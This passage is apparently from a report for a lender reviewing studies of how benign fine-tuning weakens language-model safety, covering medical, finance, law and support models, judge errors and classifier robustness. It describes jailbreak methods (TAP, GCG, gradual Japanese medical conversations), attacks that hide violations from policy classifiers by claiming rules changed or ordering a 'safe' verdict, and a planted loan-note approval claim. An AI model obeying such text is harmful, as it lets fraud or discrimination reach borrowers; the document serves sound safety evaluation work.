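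Fine-tuning on public datasets may also have different effects from fine-tuning on a company's own records. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained open chat models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. On the plain requests in SORRY-Bench, the average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10%, and the models gave many more harmful answers. The loss was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal details. Loan files have a different format, but they are also full of personal details and contain no examples of refusals.

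### The language of the test

A company that serves customers in several languages may miss the loss if it tests only in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and used each language version to fine-tune six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. With repeated runs and different settings, they produced 351 fine-tuned models. They tested these with SORRY-Bench and called its prompts adversarial, although the prompts are undisguised requests.

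The table shows the share of English requests that got a harmful answer from the three smallest models, before fine-tuning and after one pass over the examples in English, Portuguese or Hindi.

| Starting model | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

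Fine-tuning on the same harmless content did more damage to Gemma and Llama when it was in Portuguese or Hindi than in English. Qwen's improvement is doubtful, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests after training and may have become worse at answering anything. Hawkins and colleagues used a strong LoRA setting that multiplied the trained addition to the weights by eight. When they reduced the multiplier to two, Gemma's rate still rose, but only to between 36.8% and 44.8%.

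The larger models changed less in English, but some of their loss of robustness appeared only in other languages. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when Hawkins and colleagues trained and tested it in English. After training in Portuguese, it gave harmful answers to four times as many Portuguese requests as before. Across all the models, the relative increase in harmful answers was larger in the language of the training data than in the English-only comparison in two thirds of cases. The starting rates in those languages were usually lower, so the same absolute increase was a larger relative one. The judge scored machine translations of the answers, so comparisons between languages are less exact than comparisons within one.

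Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even in a language that is absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Lost in Refusal* (November 2026), Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. This took little more than an hour on a laptop. They tested the model with 291 plain harmful requests in each language. The share of answers flagged by an automatic classifier rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, with no detectable change in English. When they left out the Korean examples and used more English and Chinese ones, the Korean share rose by about the same amount.

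### Whether the whole model gets worse

These losses might reflect general damage to the model from fine-tuning, rather than damage to safety in particular. Nikkumbh and colleagues found some support for this, since their training lowered the model's score on general instructions from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7. But when they shrank the trained weight changes to a quarter of their size, the general score did not detectably fall, and the flagged share of Korean answers still rose by 4 points.

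They also replaced the trained changes with random ones of the same size. The random changes moved the Korean share by at most 0.3 points, compared with 14.1 points for the trained changes. The damage therefore depends on the direction in which training moves the weights, not just on the distance. This agrees with the steady drift in a harmful direction that Wang and colleagues observed during benign fine-tuning.

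Success at the new task gives little warning that a model has become less safe. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained another copy of the model to summarise news articles. Its summaries came closer to the human-written ones, but the flagged share of its Korean answers rose by 4.5 points. Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant from Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between changes in harmful answers and changes in scores on a short knowledge test. As harmful answers became more common, scores tended to rise in Gemma-3-1B and fall in Llama-3.2-1B.

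### Medical models and their general-purpose counterparts

Experiments with freshly trained models show what fine-tuning can do, but companies often download a specialised model that somebody else has trained. Medical models offer the best comparisons because many have an obvious general-purpose counterpart.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 such pairs. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room and received 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient medicine labelled for someone else. The commands included no attempt at manipulation. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

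The medical models broke the principles 3.4 percentage points less often than their counterparts on average, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Seven of the 14 did better than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models and the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, the Aloe models and the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma got worse.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Models in the Llama family, from which many of the medical models descend, already broke the principles by obeying harmful commands in 80.7% of cases on average. Like the credit-risk assistant on fair lending, they had little room to get worse.

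In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with 2,345 jailbreak conversations in Japanese, each of which led the model step by step towards breaking a Japan Medical Association guideline. A typical conversation opens with an innocent academic question, moves the subject into fiction and ends with the harmful request. Two language models scored every response from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score across all models fell from about 9.5 at the opening question to 5.5 at the final request.

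Two of the medical models, from a developer called Intelligent Internet, had known starting models from the Qwen3 family:

| Size | Starting model | After medical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32 billion weights | 6.40 | 4.85 |

Both medical versions were easier to manipulate, and the larger one lost more robustness. Nakao and Takemoto did not include these two models, so the difference in results may come from the developer's training rather than the type of test. Someone would have to run both tests on the same pairs to find out whether medical training harms resistance to jailbreaks but not to plain commands.

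The scores are reasonably sound. Three people scored a sample of 327 responses, and the automatic scores differed from theirs by 1.5 points on average. This difference is about as large as the effect of fine-tuning, but random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of responses. Errors would not cancel out if the medical models' style consistently skewed the automatic judges' scores, which sometimes happens with such judges.

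### Tests that contradict one another

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and controlled adaptations of open models, using general safety tests and tests specific to medicine and law. The changes from the starting models were large, and models frequently improved on some tests while getting worse on others. Khan and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer the safety of a fine-tuned model from tests of its starting model. Because results can differ so much between tests, a company could also publish one accurate, favourable result and still give a false impression of its model's safety.

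Differences between judges explain only some of these contradictions. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave each fine-tuned model 1,840 plain harmful requests from four sources and used the same classifier to judge all the answers. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave clearly fewer harmful answers than its starting model to requests from SORRY-Bench, but more to requests from BeaverTails, which the team had filtered to keep only unmistakably harmful ones.

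Refusal rates can differ widely between benchmarks when the scoring methods differ as well as the requests. Seth and colleagues found that the medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but 22.1% of AdvBench requests. Both sets contain plain harmful requests, but HarmBench's classifier classifies answers by whether they carry out the harmful behaviour, whereas for AdvBench the researchers only checked whether answers opened with a standard refusal phrase. A model that responds to a harmful request with vague medical advice would pass the HarmBench test and fail the AdvBench one.

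Seth and colleagues give an example of such a response from their smaller clinical assistant. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements, neither answering nor refusing. But phrase-matching does not always make a model look worse. The same assistant refused 81.5% of AdvBench requests and only 57.5% of HarmBench requests, the reverse of the larger model's pattern. Someone would have to read the answers to know which figure is closer to the truth in each case.

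Averaging several tests reduces each one's influence but doesn't remove it. The larger medical model's refusal rate averaged 56.5% across seven tests, and would have averaged about 62% without AdvBench. A company would learn more from the separate results, each with its judge named, than from either average.

### Answers that automatic judges misread

A policy classifier is a model that judges whether a text breaks a set of rules. Developers train these classifiers mostly on ordinary conversations, but a fine-tuned model may produce text that looks nothing like those conversations.

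Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some of their models to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. The models then sometimes responded to harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard, Meta's policy classifier, labelled many of these responses unsafe. After this training, the measured share of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B. Most of this increase probably comes from classifier errors, because a single letter cannot give harmful instructions.

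Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on four tasks with checkable answers, and the losses look modest without those two results. In the other 14 combinations, the most accurate version of each model gave harmful answers more often than its starting model in nine cases and less often in five. The largest increase was just under 8 percentage points. Seth and colleagues found far larger changes, but they measured refusals. A model can stop refusing and still give a safe answer, for example by explaining why a plan is dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues confirmed this by applying two judges to the same answers. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which measures compliance with the request, usually counted more failures than Llama Guard, which detects harmful content. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

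The problem matters for compliance work because many compliance models produce very short outputs. If the lender trains a model to reply only "approve" or "reject", it will learn almost nothing from a general safety test. The model can no longer write malware instructions, but it can still do harm by approving a forged application. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the task. They also recommend measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model, to detect garbled answers before a judge scores them.

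### What human readers found

Nikkumbh and colleagues checked their classifier, Qwen3Guard, against native Korean speakers, who read answers from the starting model and the fine-tuned one without knowing which was which. On the prompts used for this check, the classifier reported an increase of 14.1 percentage points in unsafe answers. The three readers from outside the team found smaller increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, so the increase was real but the classifier overestimated it.

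One reason may be that the classifier reacts to the fine-tuned model's style. The team had the classifier judge answers to harmless Korean prompts that look dangerous, and the share it flagged rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning. Subtracting this from the 12.7-point increase on harmful requests leaves 7.2 points, close to the lowest human estimate. The correction is rough because nobody read the answers to the harmless prompts, and a few may have been unsafe.

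Here the judge's mistakes changed with the model. This undermines a common defence of automatic judges, because researchers often assume that a judge makes the same mistakes before and after training, which would keep the comparison fair. Switching to another classifier would not have solved the problem either. In a check of 30 Korean answers, Qwen3Guard agreed with human labels on 24, and three alternatives agreed on 18, 20 and 22.

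Human readers are an imperfect standard. One member of the team also read Korean answers without knowing their source and found no statistically clear increase in unsafe ones. The readers disagreed more sharply about a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The classifier labeled 19.2% of its Korean answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 40.3% after. The team member marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 of 150 after. Two outside readers, who reviewed answers to 50 of the same prompts, marked roughly twice as many unsafe after fine-tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues describe the increase in Granite as likely but not established.

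### Settings, timing and chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) varied training details that should not have mattered and found surprisingly large differences in measured safety. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also had a substantial effect. Three of the four researchers also worked on the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, so the two papers' criticisms are not fully independent.

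Repeated runs show roughly how much the results vary by chance. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained their model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and other random choices. The flagged share of Korean answers was 19.2%, 15.5% and 18.9%. These figures differ by up to 3.7 points, but all are clearly worse than the starting model's 5.2%. Seth and colleagues ran each of their 16 combinations only once. Their losses of 20 points or more are too large to be explained by this kind of variation, but the differences between −2.8, −4.6 and −5.6 in the maths column may be due to chance.

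Measured robustness also depends on when during fine-tuning a model is tested. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their models after each of five passes over the training data. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and less common afterwards. By the end, both of the eight-billion-weight models were about as safe as their starting models. Hawkins and colleagues also saw the strongest effects after one pass. Seth and colleagues trained for only one pass, so their figures may come from near the worst point. Nobody has explained the recovery, and a company should not count on it, since Guo and colleagues found severe damage after five passes over just 100 examples.

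The lender can manage these problems more easily than a researcher who wants a general law, because it only has to compare two models on one job. It can keep everything else fixed and repeat the training with another seed if the budget allows. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend testing every language the model will serve, running harmless prompts through the same classifier, and having a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their test contained only plain requests, so the lender would need to add jailbreaks, including some in the form its staff will see, such as a claim in a loan file note that a manager has already approved an exception.

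## Models fine-tuned for compliance work

There is little evidence about models fine-tuned for regulated work. Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant is the closest case to the lender's. They tested it against the rules of its job before and after fine-tuning, but apparently with only 24 prompts. Other researchers have tested finance and law models without testing the same models before fine-tuning, or have fine-tuned policy classifiers on data unrelated to policy. For hiring, the main result comes from a company that built its own test.

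### A credit-risk assistant and its repair

After fine-tuning the assistant, Seth and colleagues repaired it in two steps, which they call recovery and steering. Recovery changes the model's weights. The recovery methods in their software use a safety vector, which is the difference between the weights of a safety-aligned model and those of a reference model. Steering adjusts the model's internal states while it generates an answer, without changing the weights.

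| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Fair-lending prompts refused | Responses relying on protected attributes | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After recovery | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After recovery and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The fair-lending percentages from the repair also fit a test of 24 prompts, although the paper's appendix doesn't give the number. The four refusal rates therefore probably represent 2, 0, 1 and 2 refusals. Counts this small show almost nothing about refusals. If fine-tuning had made no difference, both refusals would still come before it, or both after it, about half the time by chance. A model that refuses none of 24 prompts could plausibly have a true refusal rate as high as 12%.

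The increase in biased justifications is better evidence. On the same assumption, the number of responses that relied on a protected attribute rose from 16 of 24 to 23 of 24, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

The refusal rate does not distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones. Eight of the starting model's 24 responses did not rely on a protected attribute, and at most two of those were refusals, so at least six were unbiased answers. After fine-tuning, only one response avoided protected attributes. The starting model rarely refused, so its refusal rate had little room to fall, but fine-tuning removed nearly all of its unbiased answers.

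The repair raised general refusals above their original level but did much less for fair lending. Fair-lending refusals returned to two, and biased justifications fell from 23 to 20, a change that could easily be due to chance. The source of the safety vector may explain the difference. In the team's standard procedure, the aligned model gets its extra safety training from a general dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. That dataset probably covers little lending law, so a vector made from it could strengthen ordinary refusals without teaching the model which reasons for rejecting a loan are illegal.

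Steering also took some trial and error. The team had traced the problem to the later layers of the network, but strong steering there severely damaged the assistant's usefulness. Gentler steering of the early layers gave the results in the last row. Seth and colleagues also filtered the outputs but did not report the filter's separate contribution. They gave no over-refusal figure for the assistant, so part of the rise to 97.5% could reflect greater caution about everything, although the decision-quality score did not fall.

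A lender that repeated this test would need many more than 24 prompts. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way with 24 prompts and about five with 400.

### Finance models and instructions to be fair

A lender might try to prevent biased decisions by telling the model to ignore protected attributes. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on a finance model and a general-purpose model from the same family. They used 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each model every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. The model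 had to approve or deny the loan and choose its reasons from a standard list.

The table shows how much more often each model denied the version from the minority neighbourhood, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-Open-Finance-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| Ignore neighbourhood demographics | 5.6 | 8.2 |
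| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 |

Without an added instruction, the finance model had a smaller fairness gap than the general model. But the instruction that cut the general model's gap by more than half barely changed the finance model's. A company that tested this safeguard on the general model and then deployed the finance model would get much less protection than it expected. Telling the models to act as examiners increased the gap in both.

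The finance model's reasons were also less fair in one respect. In eight of the 15 combinations, it cited insufficient cash more often for the minority neighbourhood, which the general model never did. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave this reason in 35.3% of denials, compared with 18.0% for the matched white neighbourhoods. It also cited credit history more often in seven combinations, though the applications contained no credit information. The general model showed no such difference until the researchers told it to ignore demographics. That instruction narrowed the gap in decisions, but the model then cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in ten combinations.

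Agarwal and colleagues put every prompt into one fixed chat format rather than the one Llama 3.1 had learned. They warn that this can change how strongly a model follows its system message, the part of the prompt that held the instructions. The finance model descends from Llama 3.1 8B, but the Instruct version may not be its exact starting model. Nobody tried to trick either model, so the results concern fairness in ordinary use, not resistance to manipulation.

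In a smaller comparison on German data, *Accept or Deny* (2025) found a large disparity in the loan decisions of FinMA-7B, a finance model, and none in those of LLaMA-3-8B. The models differ in size, so neither was fine-tuned from the other, and financial training may not explain the difference in their results.

### Finance and law models under attack

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on two finance models and a law model that anyone can download, including the jailbreak methods TAP and GCG. In TAP, another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works, so the attacker needs only chat access to the target model. GCG searches for a string of characters that stops the model from refusing, which requires access to the model's weights.

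The team also wrote tests for each field, with 142 finance prompts and 201 law prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated candidate prompts, and the team filtered them by hand. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | TAP | GCG | Test for the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 law model | 0% | 58% | 66% | 17.0% |
| Llama-2 finance model | 0% | 28% | 62% | 8.5% |
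| Gemma-2 finance model | 21% | 8% | 66% | 71.8% |

The two Llama models refused all 100 plain requests, so a company that tested only with those would have found nothing wrong. But more than half of the TAP attacks on the law model succeeded. Based on the percentages, the Gemma finance model gave harmful answers to 102 of the 142 finance prompts and the Llama finance model to 12, so a company can't assume that one finance model is about as safe as another.

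On the Gemma model, TAP succeeded less often than plain requests, which is odd for a jailbreak. This is probably because a different judge scored TAP. Because of that difference, TAP scores can be compared across models but not with the other columns.

Chhabra and colleagues did not report the same tests for the starting models, so their figures can't show how much of the weakness came from fine-tuning. Their two Llama models are probably among the Microsoft models that Cisco had compared with Llama-2-7B and found much easier to jailbreak.

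Their repair gave a very different result from the credit-risk case. They added the starting model's internal signal for refusal to the weights of the Gemma finance model, using no finance data, and the attack success rate on the finance prompts fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. The kind of request may explain the difference. If the finance prompts were mostly recognisable requests for help with fraud and similar crimes, the starting model would already have refused them, and a repair could restore that behaviour. The credit-risk assistant had almost no fair-lending refusals to restore.

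Companies that build finance models have noticed the gap between general safety tests and financial rules. Domyn (2026), which developed the FinRedTeamBench test, argues that general tests check for explicit requests about violence or weapons, while the danger in finance comes from plausible professional requests that disguise market misconduct as analysis. Aveni Labs' *Governance and Oversight* reports that the company's finance model, FinLLM, whose training included safety data, beat open models of similar size on average across a set of safety tests. Despite this better average, FinLLM scored slightly worse on bias, the category that matters most for fair lending.

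### Customer messages that contain personal data

Customer support is less regulated than lending, but *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, by Choudhari and Singh, is one of the few studies to use a company's real records. Strong refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10% after fine-tuning on booking-support messages. To find out which features of the data caused the damage, Choudhari and Singh trained each model separately on three versions of the messages: one without personal details, one with them, and one with them but with the two speakers' roles swapped.

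Refusals also fell in the version without personal details, though by less, so removing names and account numbers limits the damage but does not prevent it. Swapping the roles somewhat reduced leaks of personal data but did not reliably restore refusals.

Models fine-tuned on personal details also repeated them. More than 10% of their responses to the SORRY-Bench prompts both were harmful and leaked personal data. Some models leaked sensitive identifiers when asked philosophical questions, or returned the conversation to bookings. The starting models had never seen these customers' details, so they could not have leaked them. Fine-tuning on personal records therefore made the models easier to manipulate and gave attackers more to gain by doing so.

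Choudhari and Singh conclude that companies should treat removing personal data as both a safety measure and a legal duty. Their results support this more strongly for leaks than for refusals, since a model can't repeat an account number that was never in its training data. To learn from past lending decisions, an assistant needs applicants' income and debts but not their names or addresses, so a lender could follow the advice with little effect on the task.

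Removing identifiers solves only part of the privacy problem, because the assistant will still see applicants' details during use. Goel, Emde and colleagues found in *Privacy Collapse* that benign fine-tuning can damage a model's judgement about who should receive which information. They tested six models, both open-weight and closed, with five fine-tuning datasets. Several harmless features of the data caused the problem, including exposure to user information, emotional dialogue, and code that printed its internal variables for debugging. After fine-tuning, the models gave private information to software tools that should not have had it, and carried it over from one context to another.

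The models in that study kept their high scores on standard safety tests. In the booking-support study, ordinary refusals fell sharply as well, so the company could have noticed a problem. A lender's assistant could pass every refusal test and still reveal an applicant's debts to the wrong person, and the lender would need a separate privacy test to find out.

### Policy classifiers after further training

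Many companies put a policy classifier in front of an assistant to block requests that break the rules. A lender might want to fine-tune the classifier too, to teach it the lender's own policy. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that this is dangerous. They used LoRA to fine-tune IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's Llama Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard on 2,000 examples from Alpaca. They then sent each classifier 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords that indicate a refusal.

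| Classifier | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion weights) | 85% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 5% | 15% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 35% | 5% |

The result for Llama Guard shows that a keyword search is unsuitable for testing classifiers. Before any fine-tuning, this widely used classifier apparently refused one harmful prompt in 20, and the search counted 90% of its outputs as ambiguous. A classifier is meant to output a verdict such as "unsafe" rather than a refusal, so the test may have measured how often the outputs sounded like refusals more than how often the classifiers caught harmful prompts.

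Granite Guardian's drop from 17 refusals to none is too large to be chance, but it may not have the cause that Hossain and colleagues suggest. They argue that the classifier stores its knowledge of harm in a few directions, which fine-tuning overwrites. In the last layer, however, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly 0.00, as did the similarity between the old and new internal states. Both would happen if the layer had started to output only zeros, as it might after a numerical error in training. The researchers also report that 77% of the change in the internal states lay in the safety directions. If the new states were all zeros, that figure would describe only the original states and would not help identify what fine-tuning damages.

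The team ran a larger test on WildGuard, using prompts from four public sets and Llama Guard as the judge. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. This is better evidence of a change, but attack success rate suits assistants that write answers. A company using a classifier like WildGuard needs to know how many violations it misses and how many legitimate requests it blocks.

The training data also limit what the study can show about compliance work. Alpaca's everyday instructions teach a classifier to answer requests instead of judging them. A lender would train it on permitted and forbidden requests labelled with the correct verdicts, which would give it practice at judging. That training might still make the classifier worse at catching violations outside the lender's policy, but this experiment doesn't test that. Hossain and colleagues found that a penalty on changes along the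 safety directions kept Granite Guardian's measured refusal rate at 75%.

The study does justify asking companies that fine-tune a classifier to retest it on general harms as well as on their own policies, because the assistant it screens for may depend on it for both.

### Policy classifiers under attack

Even without further training, many classifiers handle regulated subjects badly. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test from over 1,000 rules, which they extracted from more than 150 official policies in eight fields, including finance, law and human resources. They had language models with few safeguards write examples that break the rules, then rewrote these into similar examples that obey them. A good classifier has to flag the violations without flagging the compliant versions.

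Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and an older OpenAI text filter each flagged 0.0% of the financial violations. Both companies built their filters mainly to detect hate, violence and sexual content, and a request for help with insider trading contains none of these.

A high catch rate can be just as misleading. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the violations in law, more than any other classifier, but its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 62.2 out of 100. If the test contained equal numbers of violations and lawful examples, as its construction suggests, the classifier also flagged about 92% of the lawful ones and would block nearly everything a legal team asked.

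Kang and colleagues then attacked the five strongest classifiers. They combined each violation with a claim that the risk categories had changed, a distracting puzzle, or an order to call the content safe, and used an automatic search to refine the wording. They used only violations that all five classifiers had caught without an attack, so each successful attack hid a violation that the classifier would otherwise have caught. The table shows the share of violations that each classifier caught without an attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

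| Classifier | Finance: caught | Finance: attacks that succeeded | Law: caught | Law: attacks that succeeded | Human resources: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77.1% | 3.6% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 34.7% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 75.6% | 33.2% | 55.7% | 38.8% | 86.4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 60.9% | 42.0% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 68.9% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 62.8% | 58.8% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 96.4% |
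| Granite Guardian (5 billion) | 74.3% | 84.2% | 50.7% | 86.3% | 99.3% |

In finance, WildGuard and Granite Guardian look almost equally good until somebody attacks them. If the attacks worked equally well on everything that each classifier normally catches, WildGuard would still catch about 74% of financial violations:

0.771 × (1 − 0.036) ≈ 0.74

Granite Guardian would catch about 12%:

0.743 × (1 − 0.842) ≈ 0.12

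A lender that chose between them by ordinary accuracy would be choosing almost at random with respect to robustness.

All five classifiers were weaker in human resources than in finance or law. Under attack, WildGuard missed more than a third of violations and Granite Guardian missed nearly all. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern within the European Union's AI Act, where attacks succeeded less often against clearly prohibited practices than against milder risks such as bias in insurance. They suggest that the classifiers have clearer boundaries for severe harms. If so, compliance work is hard for the classifiers because many violations in hiring and lending resemble normal business.

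These figures come from text that language models wrote, and real employees may phrase their requests differently. Several of the classifiers also have newer versions. The difference between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is the more lasting result, and a company can measure it for whichever classifier it uses.

### Training a model to decline unlawful profiling

The starting models in the loan cases already handled discrimination poorly, so preserving their behaviour during fine-tuning would not have made them safe. A company may have to teach the model the relevant rule. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for profiling, which means scoring or sorting people by traits the model guesses, such as religion or national origin. Scale AI, which sells training data and services to AI developers, published the results on 1 December.

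The company wrote 260 requests to profile people and paired each with a lawful version that left out the profiling. For example, flagging job candidates who are probably foreign-born is profiling, while ranking them by interview score is ordinary work. The company then used reinforcement learning to train Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an open-weight NVIDIA model with 74 billion parameters, at a computing cost of about $186.

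Bolt declined 8% of the profiling requests on the first try before training and 59% afterwards. It completed 99.8% of the lawful twins both before and after, so it had not simply learned to avoid questions about candidates or borrowers. After training, it also declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas absent from the training data. This suggests that it learned something general about profiling and not just the wording of the training examples.

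The side effects were small. Bolt refused slightly more harmless requests on one over-refusal test and left slightly more questions unanswered on one bias test. Its ability to follow instructions did not measurably change.

The result is encouraging because the training had a low cost, produced a large improvement and caused almost no loss of legitimate work. But the trained model still complied with 41% of the profiling requests, far too many for a lender to rely on it alone. The company that did the training also wrote the test, and an outside test could give a lower figure. The example requests state openly what the user wants. A manager who knows that profiling is illegal might instead ask for "cultural fit" scores, which the model would probably decline less often.

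In the same project, Scale AI trained a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, to resist disguised requests for help with weapons and attacks. Its risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3 (lower is better), but its over-refusal rate rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. This training therefore led to more refusals of legitimate requests than the profiling training did, although the models and tests differ. Scale AI reports the two improvements for separate models, so it is unclear whether one model can gain both without refusing even more.

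A lender would also want to train Bolt on its own loan files afterwards. The 59% figure is for the model before that training, which might weaken the new behaviour as it weakens ordinary refusals.

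## How the choice of training method and data affects robustness

In most direct comparisons, cheaper training reduced a model's robustness less than more expensive training did, probably because it changed the starting model less. But a method that changes a model less may also teach it less, so a fair comparison needs models that do the new task equally well. Few researchers have made that comparison.

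### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA could protect refusals because it restricts training to a few patterns of change in each matrix, so a short run may not change the model much. Guo and colleagues think this limits the disturbance in the last layers, where they locate the loss of refusals. But small changes can add up over a longer run, so LoRA may only delay the damage.

Research on adding safety to models that lack it supports the idea that LoRA disturbs existing abilities less than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested safety training on models that reason step by step before they answer. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and, in most settings, kept their reasoning scores close to the original. If LoRA disturbs existing abilities less in general, it should also disturb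 refusals less.

In September 2026, Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on everyday instructions from Alpaca. They also tested full fine-tuning with ASAM (adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation), which steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the model's error. For each update, ASAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the error most, calculates the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This takes two gradient calculations per update instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

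The table shows the attack success rate on plain harmful requests and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 100 or 5,000 examples.

| Model and method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (6.2% and 68.6% before training) | | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
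| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (7.3% and 74.3% before training) | | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 61.9% |
| LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

With 100 examples, LoRA did not reduce robustness, and ASAM lessened the sharp drop, much more for Qwen than for Llama. With 5,000 examples, ASAM made almost no difference, and LoRA no longer protected Llama well. ASAM helped for longer in models that the team had first given extra safety training. In the Llama version with 10,000 additional safety examples, the attack success rate after 5,000 Alpaca examples was 49.4% with ASAM and 67.6% without. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to drift that accumulates as training continues, which is consistent with the steady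 movement in a harmful direction that Wang and colleagues measured.

These figures do not compare the methods at equal task performance. Alpaca's open-ended instructions have no single correct answers, and the team did not measure how well each model learned to follow them. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned Llama scored 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so no company would deploy it. The LoRA run on 100 examples consisted of about 20 updates and may have taught the model very little. If both models worked and had learned the task, the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning could be much smaller than the difference in the table.

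A fair comparison would also tune the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, separately for each method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods by training a small classifier to recognise unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning at first seemed about 2 percentage points more accurate than LoRA. With the learning rate tuned for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, averaged over 15 runs each, a negligible difference. LoRA's results also varied much less from run to run. This experiment tested accuracy, however, and no published experiment seems to have matched the two methods in this way and then tried to jailbreak both models.

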